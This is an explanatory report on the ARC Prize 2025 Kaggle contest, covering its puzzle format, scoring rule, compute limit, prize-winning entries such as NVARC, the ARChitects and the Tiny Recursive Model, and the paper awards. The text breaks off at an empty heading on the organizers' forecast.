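# The ARC Prize 2025 Kaggle Results and Whether Compute-Limited Entries Can Reach 85 Percent

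## The contest, its compute limit and the 85 percent target

ARC Prize 2025 was an open programming contest that offered $700,000 for software that could solve 85% of a hidden set of grid puzzles. The best entry scored 24.03%. In the 2026 edition, whose results came out on December 4, 2026, four teams passed 85% and the best scored 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, holds the contest on Kaggle, a website that runs entrants' programs on its own machines. The puzzles come from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark the foundation released in March 2025. "ARC" stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the name AI researcher François Chollet gave the first version in 2019, and "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system that efficiently acquires new skills and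 solves problems it was not designed or trained for. The puzzles therefore require no language or facts about the world, only notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children have by about age four. Each puzzle has its own rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one.

### The puzzles and the scoring rule

A puzzle (the organizers say "task") shows the solver a few pairs of colored grids, typically three. In every pair the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and then draw the output for a new input, the test input. Grids run from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten colors, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a miniature example on 2×2 grids, of which two demonstration pairs are enough to show the idea:

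| | Input (top row / bottom row) | Output (top row / bottom row) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

In both demonstrations, the one colored cell spreads over the whole grid, wherever it started, so the answer is a grid of four 8s. The solver may submit two answers. If the first has three 8s and a 0, it earns nothing, because the grid's size and every cell must match. If the second is a grid of four 8s, the solver still gets full credit.

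Real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are much larger and usually combine several rules. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), describes one in which the solver must crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the colored objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In other puzzles, the solver must place objects one after another, with each position depending on the last, or interpret a symbol whose meaning can be learned only from the puzzle itself. For example, the number of holes in a rectangle might determine the color of other shapes. The designers chose such combinations to defeat brute-force search, in which a program tries huge numbers of simple grid operations until one fits the examples.

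Some puzzles have more than one test input. Of the candidates that the organizers tried out on people, 68% had one, 29% had two and 3% had three, with a handful at four. A solver gets two attempts at each test input. The rules page for the 2026 edition, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, defines the final score as "the average across all task test outputs", which could mean that a puzzle with two test inputs counts double. The published 2025 scores rule that out. Fourth and fifth place stood at 6.67% and 6.53%, a gap of 0.14 points. If every test output weighed the same, then even with three outputs for each of 120 puzzles a single output would be worth 0.28 points, twice the gap. All five prize-winning scores do fit this formula:

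score = (1/120) × the sum, over all 120 puzzles, of (test inputs solved ÷ test inputs in the puzzle)

Every puzzle carries equal weight, and a solver that gets one of a puzzle's two test inputs right earns half credit for that puzzle. The winning score of 24.03% is equivalent to solving about 28.83 puzzles, while the 85% target would require 102.

The organizers also wanted to show that ordinary people can solve these puzzles. Between November 2024 and May 2025, they tested 407 people, paying each $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every puzzle solved. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle in the final evaluation sets, and at least two untrained testers solved it within two attempts, the same number that programs get (ARC Prize, 2025).

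The organizers discarded candidate puzzles that too few people could solve, so the 100% describes the puzzles they kept and is a poor measure of how well one person does. Individual testers succeeded on about 66% of the puzzles they attempted. A critical post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, adds that the paper gives little information about who the testers were or how the organizers recruited them. The paper does report that occupation, technical experience and mathematical background had no clear relationship with performance.

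### Three evaluation sets

ARC-AGI-2 has about 1,000 public training puzzles of mixed difficulty and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each. Anyone can download the public evaluation set, so scores on it are the weakest evidence, because a developer may have looked at the puzzles or repeatedly adjusted a program until it did well on them. The semi-private set is hidden from entrants, and scores on it determine the live standings during the contest. ARC Prize also uses this set to test commercial models, which requires sending the puzzles to the servers of the companies that own them. To limit the exposure, it relies on agreements that the companies keep no data, and it monitors whether the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows. Scores on the private set, which only a few trusted parties can see, determine the prizes.

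Every score an entrant receives reveals a little about the hidden puzzles, since a change to the program that raises the score must have suited some of them. Four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private puzzles for both feedback and the final ranking. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that entrants had by then received on the order of 10,000 scores on those puzzles. To limit this leakage, the paper proposed one hidden set for feedback and another for the final ranking, and the 2025 contest adopted the idea. Each submission ran on all 240 hidden puzzles, but entrants saw only their semi-private score while the contest was open. Kaggle calculated the private score once, after the contest closed.

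Tuning a program to the live standings therefore earned nothing by itself. The organizers divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point between sets, so a program that scores far worse on the private set than in the standings has probably been overfitted. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence of overfitting, because with only 120 puzzles, a program whose true ability is 25% will typically score about four points too high or too low by chance.

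### Dates, prizes and the duty to publish

The contest opened on March 26, 2025 and took final submissions until November 3. Papers were due on November 9, and the organizers set December 5 for the announcement of the winners. The prize money came to $1 million in four parts, as the archived contest page of ARC Prize lists them:

- **Grand prize, $700,000.** For scoring at least 85% on the private set within the Kaggle limits, shared among at most five teams. If nobody qualified, the prize would carry over to the next year.
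- **Top scores, $50,000.** $25,000 for first place, $10,000 for second and $5,000 each for third to fifth, whatever the scores.
- **Papers, $75,000.** $50,000, $20,000 and $5,000 for the papers that best advanced understanding of the problem. Each had to describe a working entry.
- **Reserve, $175,000.** For prizes to be announced later.

The rules required entrants to release their own code and methods under a public-domain license, and any outside code they used had to have a license that allowed public sharing. In 2025 the organizers also began requiring teams to publish their solutions before learning their private scores, so a team could no longer see that it had a valuable result and then decide to keep its method secret.

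### What the compute limit covers

Kaggle ran every entry on a machine with four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors, which data centers use to run AI models. Each entry had twelve hours for all 240 hidden puzzles and no internet connection. ARC Prize valued this computing time at about $50.

Twelve hours spread over 240 puzzles allows an average of three minutes of the whole machine per puzzle, or twelve chip-minutes, since the machine has four chips. A program could use less time on easy puzzles and more on hard ones. Human testers happened to work at a similar pace, averaging 2.7 minutes to complete a puzzle. Dividing $50 by 240 gives about $0.21 per puzzle, in line with the $0.20 that Chollet and colleagues give for the winning entry. The contest page also listed an efficiency of roughly $2.50 per puzzle for the grand prize, but that is twelve times what the hardware permits, so in practice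 the hardware set the limit.

Commercial systems cost far more to run. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on the semi-private puzzles of the older ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. Even the lower cost was nearly a thousand times what the Kaggle contest later allowed per puzzle.

The organizers tied the prize to a budget because they consider a score meaningful only alongside the budget used to reach it. Many methods generate candidate solutions and check them against the examples, and such a method can always score higher with more computing. Chollet and colleagues gave the example of a program by Ryan Greenblatt, which had a commercial language model write thousands of small programs per puzzle and reached 42% on a leaderboard with looser limits. They estimated that the same approach could reach 85%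 on ARC-AGI-1 by generating and debugging about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles.

The compute limit applies only to the final run. Entrants could train a model beforehand on any hardware, for as long as they could afford, and then submit it. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained before the run on more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks (puzzles made by a program). Test-time training, in which a program trains its model further on the examples in the puzzles it is about to solve, can happen only during the run, so it counts toward the twelve hours. The cost of $0.21 per puzzle therefore includes test-time training but excludes the cost of building the system beforehand.

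The ban on internet access kept entrants from using the strongest models of the day, such as GPT and Claude, which run on their owners' servers. Entrants had to include everything in the submission, so they could use only models they had trained themselves and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. ARC Prize kept a separate leaderboard for commercial systems, without the compute limit and without prizes.

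### The 2024 contest and the origin of the 85 percent figure

The first ARC Prize ran from June to November 2024 on ARC-AGI-1. A team named the ARChitects won with 53.5% on the private set, and the grand prize, then $600,000, went unclaimed. Another team, MindsAI, had scored 55.5% but chose not to publish its code, and ARC Prize (2024) ruled it ineligible. The new order of publishing and scoring was meant to prevent this. Entries in 2024 ran for up to twelve hours on a single, older P100 chip, at a cost of about $10 for 100 puzzles. ARC Prize described the 2025 allowance as double that of 2024, which is true per puzzle ($0.21 against $0.10), although the total rose fivefold. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of ARC-AGI-1 but replaced the puzzles, which had several weaknesses. The organizers found that entries to the 2020 contest, taken together, had solved 49% of the private set, always with some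 form of brute-force search, so nearly half the puzzles revealed little about reasoning. The private set was also small and had been reused many times. The public evaluation puzzles seemed easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two hard to compare.

The 2025 contest kept the 85% threshold from 2024. Neither the organizers' report on the 2024 contest nor the ARC-AGI-2 paper derives the number. It probably began as an estimate of how well people do on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The ARC-AGI-2 paper describes the o3 preview, which scored 76% and 88%, as "surpassing the nominal human baseline for the first time", which puts that baseline below 88%. The estimate cannot have been firm, because two people who worked through the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and the paper says the organizers never measured human performance on ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles under consistent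 conditions.

The 85% target matches no human measurement on ARC-AGI-2. It is well above the 66% individual testers scored and below the 100% they reached collectively. The puzzles had also become far harder for programs. The foundation ran the ARChitects' 2024 entry on both semi-private sets, and it scored 56% on the old one and 2.5% on the new one. The paper treats scores below 5% on the new set as noise.

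## The 2025 scores and how the leading entries worked

ARC Prize 2025 drew 1,455 teams, which submitted 15,154 entries. None came near 85%, so the grand prize carried over to 2026. ARC Prize awarded the five top-score prizes on the private scores:

| Place | Team | Private score | Equivalent in puzzles (of 120) | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVARC | 24.03% | 28.83 | $25,000 |
| 2 | the ARChitects | 16.53% | 19.83 | $10,000 |
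| 3 | MindsAI | 12.64% | 15.17 | $5,000 |
| 4 | Lonnie | 6.67% | 8.00 | $5,000 |
| 5 | G. Barbadillo | 6.53% | 7.83 | $5,000 |

The top three teams all relied on test-time training, and so did Barbadillo's best entry.

### How test-time training works

A language model produces text one token, or short piece of text, at a time. To apply one to ARC puzzles, a team writes each grid as a sequence of colors, usually with one token per cell. The team then trains the model on many thousands of puzzles to continue the sequence with the correct output grid. This teaches the model common operations, but each hidden puzzle has its own rule. Test-time training adapts the model to that rule using the puzzle's demonstration pairs, which include their answers.

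Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues, who competed as Giotto.ai, describe the procedure in detail. For a puzzle with three demonstration pairs, it runs as follows:

1. The program treats the first pair as if it were the test. The model receives the other two pairs and the first input, and has to produce the first output. The program then does the same with the second and third pairs, which makes three practice puzzles.
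2. The program adds altered copies of the practice puzzles, in which it has rotated or reflected every grid or swapped colors throughout. Giotto.ai ended up with 20 to 60 practice puzzles for each real one.
3. The model trains briefly on the practice puzzles. Only a small set of added parameters changes.
4. The model answers the real test input. The program then removes the added parameters and starts the next puzzle from the original model.

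The technique in step 3 is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model's parameters sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, multiplied by a fixed factor α:

W′ = W + α·BA

If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. With Giotto.ai's setting, B has only 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. That saves time and memory, and Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues believe it also keeps the model from memorizing the few examples.

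*Product of Experts with LLMs* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, 2025) gives training times for two models, the slower of which took 51 seconds per puzzle on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The contest machine allowed an average of twelve minutes of chip time per puzzle, so a team could do this training and still have time to search for answers.

Test-time training produced large gains wherever teams measured them. Giotto.ai's full system solved 46% of the 177 puzzles the team made for its own tests, compared with 14% without test-time training. Barbadillo (2025), in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*, recalls an improvement from 11% to 33% in the 2024 contest.

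### NVARC: slow reasoning before the contest, a small model during it

NVARC consisted of two NVIDIA employees, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. Models that reason at length, by writing long chains of thought or running code, were too slow for Kaggle's time limit. According to NVIDIA (2025), the team therefore did this reasoning beforehand and used it to produce synthetic puzzles. Its pipeline generated puzzles in stages, broke them down into concepts and used progressively stronger open-weight models. The team then trained a much smaller model, with about 4 billion parameters, on the results. During the contest run, this model only had to recognize patterns and adapt them to each puzzle.

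For its run, NVARC built on the ARChitects' winning 2024 program, which applies test-time training, then searches for candidate answers and ranks them.

The search uses the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens chosen so far gives the probability of the partial grid, which can only fall as the grid grows. The program follows every continuation but abandons a partial grid once its probability drops below a threshold. In 2024 the ARChitects set the threshold at 17%. Since the probabilities of all possible grids add up to 100%, at most five complete grids can pass.

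To rank the candidates, the program rotates, reflects or recolors the whole puzzle, uses the model to calculate each candidate's probability in every version, and multiplies those probabilities. Suppose grid A gets 50% in the upright version and 2% in a rotated one, while grid B gets 20% in both. The products are 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B, so B ranks higher. The reasoning is that a correct answer should remain plausible in every version, while many wrong answers look plausible in only one.

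NVARC combined an improved version of this program with components from the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of about 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer (ARC Prize, 2025). NVIDIA attributes the win to synthetic data, test-time training and careful engineering, but its announcement gives no score for any of them alone.

Other teams' experience suggests that synthetic tasks help only if they are varied enough. Barbadillo wrote 32 puzzle generators that could produce unlimited examples, but the models trained on them solved no real ARC puzzles. The ARChitects had a language model write programs that draw screens resembling Atari games, and tried to turn these into puzzles. Only one attempt in 50 to 100 was good enough, and a set of 150 such puzzles improved results too little for the team to continue. NVARC's pipeline may well account for its lead. The ARChitects had the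 same search and ranking methods and scored 7.5 points less, although their final entry also used a different kind of model.

NVARC's program could also be improved on the same hardware. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) combined NVARC's program with a search program that contains no neural network and reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

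### The ARChitects: filling in the whole grid at once

The ARChitects spent the first half of the contest improving their 2024 program. They made the search 4.7 times faster, which let them lower the threshold from 17% to 7%, and they ranked candidates from 32 views instead of eight. On August 11 this version scored 16.94% in the live standings. The three members then changed course because a model that writes a grid cell by cell cannot go back and correct an early mistake, according to the team's account, published by its computing sponsor, Lambda (2025). This hurt most in puzzles that require fitting pieces together or simulating a process, and even diagonal lines caused trouble.

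The final entry used LLaDA-8B, an open-weight masked-diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Such a model starts from a grid in which every cell contains a "mask" token, a placeholder for missing content. It predicts all the cells together, giving each one a probability for every color. In the usual procedure, the program repeatedly picks definite colors, masks some of the cells again and has the model fill them in.

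The ARChitects found that the program doesn't have to pick definite colors between rounds. The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and vectors can be mixed, so a cell can enter the next round as, for example, 25% black and 75% blue. The program also adds the mask token's vector to every cell. In training, that token had always marked cells the model needed to fill in, and adding it everywhere caused the model to revise the entire grid. The team called this soft-masking. The contest entry ran 102 such rounds per puzzle, in two series of 51 with a fresh start in between.

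On difficult puzzles, the grid often alternated between two or more versions, so the program submitted the two that appeared most often. The final entry used different views of the puzzle during revision, with a new random rotation or coloring in each round. ARC Prize's summary credits the entry with "perspective-based scoring", but that describes the ranking in the team's earlier program.

This method requires the size of the answer grid in advance, so the team used a second model to predict it. On public evaluation puzzles kept out of training, the main model solved about 30.5% when given the correct size, and the second model got the size right about 85% of the time. Errors in predicting the size therefore lowered the expected score to 26%, the product of the two rates. The best live score was 21.67%, which the team took as a sign of some overfitting to the public puzzles. The team thought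 a single model for both jobs would probably have done better, but the Kaggle machines had too little memory and speed to test this.

The ARChitects discovered soft-masking five days before the deadline, too late to train the model on its own unfinished grids. They made their largest gains in the last two weeks, when Lambda lent them 16 H100 chips, and concluded that they should have scaled up earlier.

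### MindsAI, Lonnie and Barbadillo

MindsAI, which competed together with the research group Tufa Labs, had used test-time training before 2025. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, argue that deep learning can acquire new abstractions if the network continues to train while it is being tested. The 2025 entry added several techniques. It combined answers from altered copies of each puzzle, used new methods in the training before the contest, and applied tokenizer dropout, which randomly changes how the program divides a grid's text into tokens so that the model cannot depend on one division.

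Lonnie Qin, who competed as Lonnie, took fourth place. ARC Prize summarized only the top three teams' methods, and its technical report cites Qin's write-up but does not describe the entry.

Guillermo Barbadillo's best entry was the ARChitects' 2024 program with three changes. It trained on each puzzle separately instead of on a group of puzzles together, ran efficiently on four chips, and used better settings. In April 2025 it scored 11.94% in the live standings, the first score above 10%. ARC Prize had measured the original program at 2.5% on the same semi-private set. The original program apparently already had most of the ability behind the higher score but had not used it on the harder puzzles.

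Barbadillo spent most of the next six months on another approach, in which a model writes a computer program for each puzzle, and could not improve on that score.

### Why writing Python programs worked poorly

Writing programs is attractive because a computer can run each one on the demonstration pairs and reject it if the outputs are wrong, which isn't possible with a grid that a model draws directly. Ryan Greenblatt had used this approach successfully on ARC-AGI-1. The Trelis team spent about three months on it and scored 1.67% on the semi-private set, or two puzzles out of 120.

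In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis attributes much of the failure to the compute limit. The share of puzzles solved grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs tried, so each further gain requires multiplying that number. Greenblatt had used thousands of programs per puzzle. The best Trelis entry used a model with 14 billion parameters to write 64 programs per puzzle and make 32 attempts to repair faulty ones. Barbadillo estimated that a model half that size could write about 512 programs per puzzle in the time allowed. With 512 programs per puzzle, a model already trained to write such programs solved about 22% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 0.8% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones.

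Test-time training also helps less with models that write programs. A model that draws grids can train on the demonstration pairs immediately, but a model that writes programs needs programs to train on and has to find them first. Barbadillo tried to get around this by relabeling failed programs as solutions to different puzzles, since a program that produces the wrong grid correctly solves a puzzle whose answer is that grid. Training on these programs raised the share of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved from 23.3% to 28.3% with the same number of attempts, but the method solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Trelis found no clear benefit from relabeling and concluded that on a limited budget it was nearly always better to spend the time writing more programs.

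Besides the compute limit, Trelis had almost no training examples as hard as the hidden puzzles. Before the contest run, it had paid thousands of dollars for commercial models to write example programs, but obtained fully correct ones for just 8 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles. Trelis also suspected that some rules, such as those about irregular shapes, are easier to describe in words than in Python. Writing programs could still work with a model that the contest did not allow. Two researchers scored in the high 20s on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by having Grok 4, a large commercial model, write and revise programs, one in Python and the other in plain language. Trelis later reached 6.67% on the semi-private set after switching to the Tiny Recursive Model, which produces grids directly.

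### Giotto.ai's system

Giotto.ai had one of the highest live scores with one of the smallest models. Its LongT5 model has about 200 million parameters, a twentieth as many as NVARC's. The team cut the model's vocabulary from 32,128 tokens to 125, so that each color always had its own token, and trained the model on 64 H100 chips. The model received grids in two reading orders, row by row and in a back-and-forth "snake". The team also trained it to fill in hidden parts of the demonstration grids.

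The program trained on each puzzle as described above and then generated about 180 candidate grids. Simple rules removed those with an impossible size or a color not found in the puzzle. The program ranked the remaining candidates by how often they appeared, then reranked the top half with a method adapted from the ARChitects, adding the logarithms of the probabilities from eight rotated and reflected views, which gives the same order as multiplying the probabilities. The whole process took about 11.7 of the twelve hours.

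Giotto.ai also measured what each part contributed, which makes its report the best evidence on how such systems work. The team removed one part at a time and ran each version five times on its 177 puzzles:

| Version | Correct grid among the candidates | Solved with two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.1% | 46.1% |
| Without test-time training | 29.9% | 13.6% |
| Without rules to remove candidates | 69.8% | 32.0% |
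| Trained without the snake order | 68.3% | 40.0% |
| Ranked only by how often a grid came up | 68.2% | 41.7% |
| Trained without filling in hidden parts | 69.2% | 43.6% |

Test-time training mattered most because it more than doubled the share of puzzles for which the model produced the correct grid. The other parts mainly helped the program select that grid from the candidates. Even the full system failed to select it for about a third of the puzzles where the model had produced it. The percentages would be lower on the contest puzzles, since Giotto.ai scored 27.08% there.

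Giotto.ai's live score history is less reliable evidence. The team started at 3.75% and later jumped from 7.08% to 12.08% when it noticed that its program had been processing only half of the hidden puzzles. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues attribute the rise from 19.86% to 25.00% to the second reading order in one passage and to "grokking" in another. Grokking is a sudden improvement that can occur when training continues long after a model has memorized its examples. The last increase, from 25.00% to 27.08%, amounts to two and a half puzzles.

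### Live scores, private scores and chance

All four prize winners with a known live score did worse on the private set. Chance alone can produce such differences. If a program solves a share p of all puzzles of this kind, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.24 and n = 120, this is √(0.24 × 0.76/120) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. About two thirds of scores fall within one standard error of a program's true ability. The live and private scores both contain this kind of error, so the difference between them varies more than either one. The last column below gives the standard error of the difference:

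| Team | Live score | Private score | Drop (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| the ARChitects | 21.67% | 16.53% | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| G. Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | 5.4 | 3.7 |

None of the drops is large enough on its own to demonstrate overfitting. All four entries dropped, but they faced the same puzzles, so a private set that happened to be slightly harder for this type of program would have lowered all their scores together. Repeated submissions also inflate live scores, because a team's best result is partly due to luck. The ARChitects made 60 submissions, 17 of them with the diffusion model.

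The live scores date from different stages of the contest. Barbadillo's is from April. An undated copy of the standings on ARC Prize's website shows the ARChitects at 16.94%, so it dates from August 11 or later, but before they reached 21.67%. MindsAI already had its 15.42% by then. NVARC was not yet in the top five, so its 27.64% came later.

Giotto.ai was first in that copy with 27.08%, more than ten points ahead of the ARChitects. Yet it won no prize, and ARC Prize's results and technical report do not mention it. Bad luck on the private set is a very unlikely explanation, because the score would have had to fall by more than four standard errors to land below Barbadillo's 6.53%. Giotto.ai may instead have declined to publish its code before receiving a private score, as ARC Prize required, which would have made it ineligible, as MindsAI was in 2024. ARC Prize's publications about the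 results do not confirm this, and Giotto.ai's own report is dated November 2025, before the winners were announced. Qin's write-up has "5th Place" in its title, although ARC Prize awarded Lonnie fourth, which suggests that some team dropped out of the ranking.

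## The paper awards and the outlook at the end of 2025

The paper prizes rewarded ideas that could help someone reach 85%, even if the accompanying entry scored poorly. Judges gave each paper zero to five points on each of six criteria: accuracy in the contest, usefulness beyond it, progress, theory, completeness and novelty. Accuracy counted for only a sixth of the total. ARC Prize defined "progress" as how much a paper raised the chance of anyone reaching 85%, and "theory" as how well it explained why a method works.

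Entrants submitted 90 papers, up from 47 in 2024. ARC Prize added five runner-up prizes of $2,500 each and eight honorable mentions to the three planned awards. None of the three winning papers came from a top-five team. NVARC, the ARChitects, MindsAI and Barbadillo received honorable mentions for their papers.

ARC Prize called 2025 the year of the refinement loop, a procedure that repeatedly proposes a solution, checks it against feedback and improves it. All three winning methods fit that description. The Tiny Recursive Model revises an answer grid, SOAR revises computer programs, and CompressARC revises the parameters of a network built for a single puzzle.

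### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI lab in Montreal won the $50,000 first prize. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) proposes a network of 7 million parameters that drafts the whole grid and then keeps revising it, as an alternative to language models that write a grid token by token.

The model works with three things: the puzzle input x, its current answer y, and a hidden state z, which serves as scratch memory. One small network f, with only two layers, updates both z and y:

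z ← f(x, y, z), six times

y ← f(y, z), once

The network updates one or the other of the two depending on whether x is in its input. The model goes through this cycle three times per improvement step and takes up to 16 steps, each starting from the y and z of the one before, for a maximum of 16 × 3 × 7 = 336 passes through the same two layers. During training, the program compares y with the correct grid after every improvement step, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it receives.

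The model scored 44.6% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-2 set. Its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two networks with 27 million parameters in total and scored 40.3% and 5.0%. A single-pass network with 27 million parameters scored 21.0% and 0%.

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested most of the design choices on Sudoku instead of ARC. Doubling the number of layers and halving the updates of z lowered Sudoku accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit when examples are scarce, but has no theory of why repetition works so much better than a larger network.

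For ARC, the program makes 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle and learns a separate identifying vector for every copy. It then chooses its answers by voting, submitting those that come up most often across the copies. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested how much these parts contribute, using the trained model that ARC Prize had used to verify the results. With one attempt per puzzle, the model solved 40.00% of the 400 public evaluation puzzles with voting and 29.25% without it. When the team replaced the identifying vectors with blank or random ones, the model solved none.

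The model therefore cannot solve a new puzzle until it has trained on the demonstration pairs to learn a vector for that puzzle. Jolicoeur-Martineau's training took about three days on four H100 chips, or nearly 300 chip-hours, while the Kaggle contest allows only 48 chip-hours on the much slower L4. An entrant has to do most of the training beforehand and adapt the model to the hidden puzzles during the run, as Trelis did to score 6.67%.

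Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the model gained little from repeated updates of the hidden state. It solved 38.25% after the first update and 40.50% after the fourth, and further updates made no difference. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that ARC Prize had found something similar in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, where the repeated improvement steps raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while the recursion inside each step added about three points. The inner loop therefore seems to matter less on ARC puzzles than the Sudoku results suggest, although Roye-Azar and colleagues examined only one trained version.

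### SOAR

SOAR won the $20,000 second prize for a way to make a language model better at writing programs by training it on its own attempts. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. The model writes 3,000 Python programs for a puzzle, and a computer runs them on the demonstration pairs.
2. The model receives faulty programs together with their wrong outputs and writes 3,000 revisions. The search favors programs that already solve more of the pairs but also tries less explored ones.
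3. Each program votes for the answer grid it produces. Its vote counts in proportion to the share of demonstration pairs it solves.
4. The team trains the model on a selection of its programs and successful repairs, and the improved model starts the next search.

The training data in step 4 includes failed programs, relabeled with a method Barbadillo also tried. The team picked up to 50 programs per puzzle, half from the most accurate and half from the least accurate, to keep the examples varied.

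Pourcel and colleagues ran four cycles on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, then two on the 400 public evaluation puzzles without using their answers. The table gives the share of evaluation puzzles solved:

| Model | Parameters | One program | Search without training | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 7 billion | 1.00% | 14.25% | 36.25% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 14 billion | 1.00% | 19.87% | 42.75% |
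| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 32 billion | 1.50% | 25.25% | 44.38% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72 billion | 1.75% | 25.62% | 44.88% |
| Mistral-Large-2 | 123 billion | 2.50% | 26.25% | 45.50% |
| All five together | | | | 52.00% |

After training, the smallest model solved more puzzles than the largest did by search alone. The 52% that ARC Prize cites comes from pooling the programs of all five models, 30,000 per puzzle. That is nearly 60 times the 512 that Barbadillo considered feasible on the contest machine.

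Trelis tested how much of this still works under the Kaggle limits. Its best Python entry used SOAR's 14-billion-parameter model, converted to a more compact number format that roughly doubled its speed. Trelis never got better results from revising programs than from writing more of them. It also considered SOAR's gains from training on the evaluation puzzles misleading, because that training drew on 6,000 attempts per puzzle. Such training mostly makes rare correct answers more common, and a contest program that has already found a correct answer can submit it without further training.

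The two teams' findings on relabeling are easier to reconcile. In SOAR's tests on training puzzles, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.3% before training, 34.7% after training on correct programs only, and 36.5% after training on a mix that included relabeled programs. Relabeling added less than two points. Trelis saw no clear benefit, but it described its own comparisons as very noisy, so it could have missed a gain that small.

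### CompressARC

The third prize, $5,000, went to Isaac Liao and Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University. Their system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and is not pretrained. For each puzzle, it starts with random parameters and trains on that puzzle alone.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) relies on the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description. For a puzzle, the description can be a program that prints every grid, including the missing answer, for which any output is allowed. Such a program can be much shorter if it uses the puzzle's rule instead of listing every cell, and it will then probably apply the same rule to the missing grid.

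Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Liao and Gu fixed most of the program in advance. A neural network turns a set of random numbers, z, into grids, and training minimizes the information needed to make those grids match the puzzle:

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy(predicted grids, known grids)

The KL term measures how much information z contains about the puzzle. The program draws z from a normal distribution with mean μ and variances Σ, and the term is zero if this is the standard normal N(0, I), which is pure noise. The cross-entropy term measures the information needed to correct the network's remaining errors. A cell adds one bit if the network gives its true color a probability of 50%, but only about 0.015 bits at 99%. The missing answer adds no bits, so the network fills it in using what it has learned from the known grids. The formula leaves out the length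 of the network's parameters, treating it as a constant.

Liao and Gu followed this process on a puzzle in which light blue lines divide the grid into boxes, and each box's color depends on its direction from the center. After 50 training steps, the network copied the lines into its answer. After 200, it drew patches of color that stopped at the lines, and after 350 it gave most boxes the right color. By the end, z held little more than the positions of the lines and a table matching colors to directions.

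CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 34.75% of the training puzzles. A standard image network trained on one puzzle at a time solved 0.75%, so training on a single puzzle does not explain the result. Much of the system's knowledge is in its design. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to choose which operations to build in, such as shifting a grid by one cell, and made the network treat rotated or recolored versions of a puzzle alike. It still fails where the built-in operations are not enough. For example, it can extend a pattern a short distance but not a long one.

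It scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, within the range the organizers regard as noise. It was also too slow for the contest when run at full length. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on an RTX 4070 graphics card, so 240 puzzles would take 80 hours, while the contest allowed 48 chip-hours.

CompressARC trains a network from scratch on the examples of one task. ARC Prize presented it and the Tiny Recursive Model as examples of this new approach, but the Tiny Recursive Model learns from many puzzles together.

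The five runners-up were Joffe and Eliasmith's *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Berman's *From Parrots to Von Neumanns*, Pang's *Efficient Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, *ARC-NCA* by Guichard and colleagues, and *ArcMemo* by Ho and colleagues.

### The organizers' forecast

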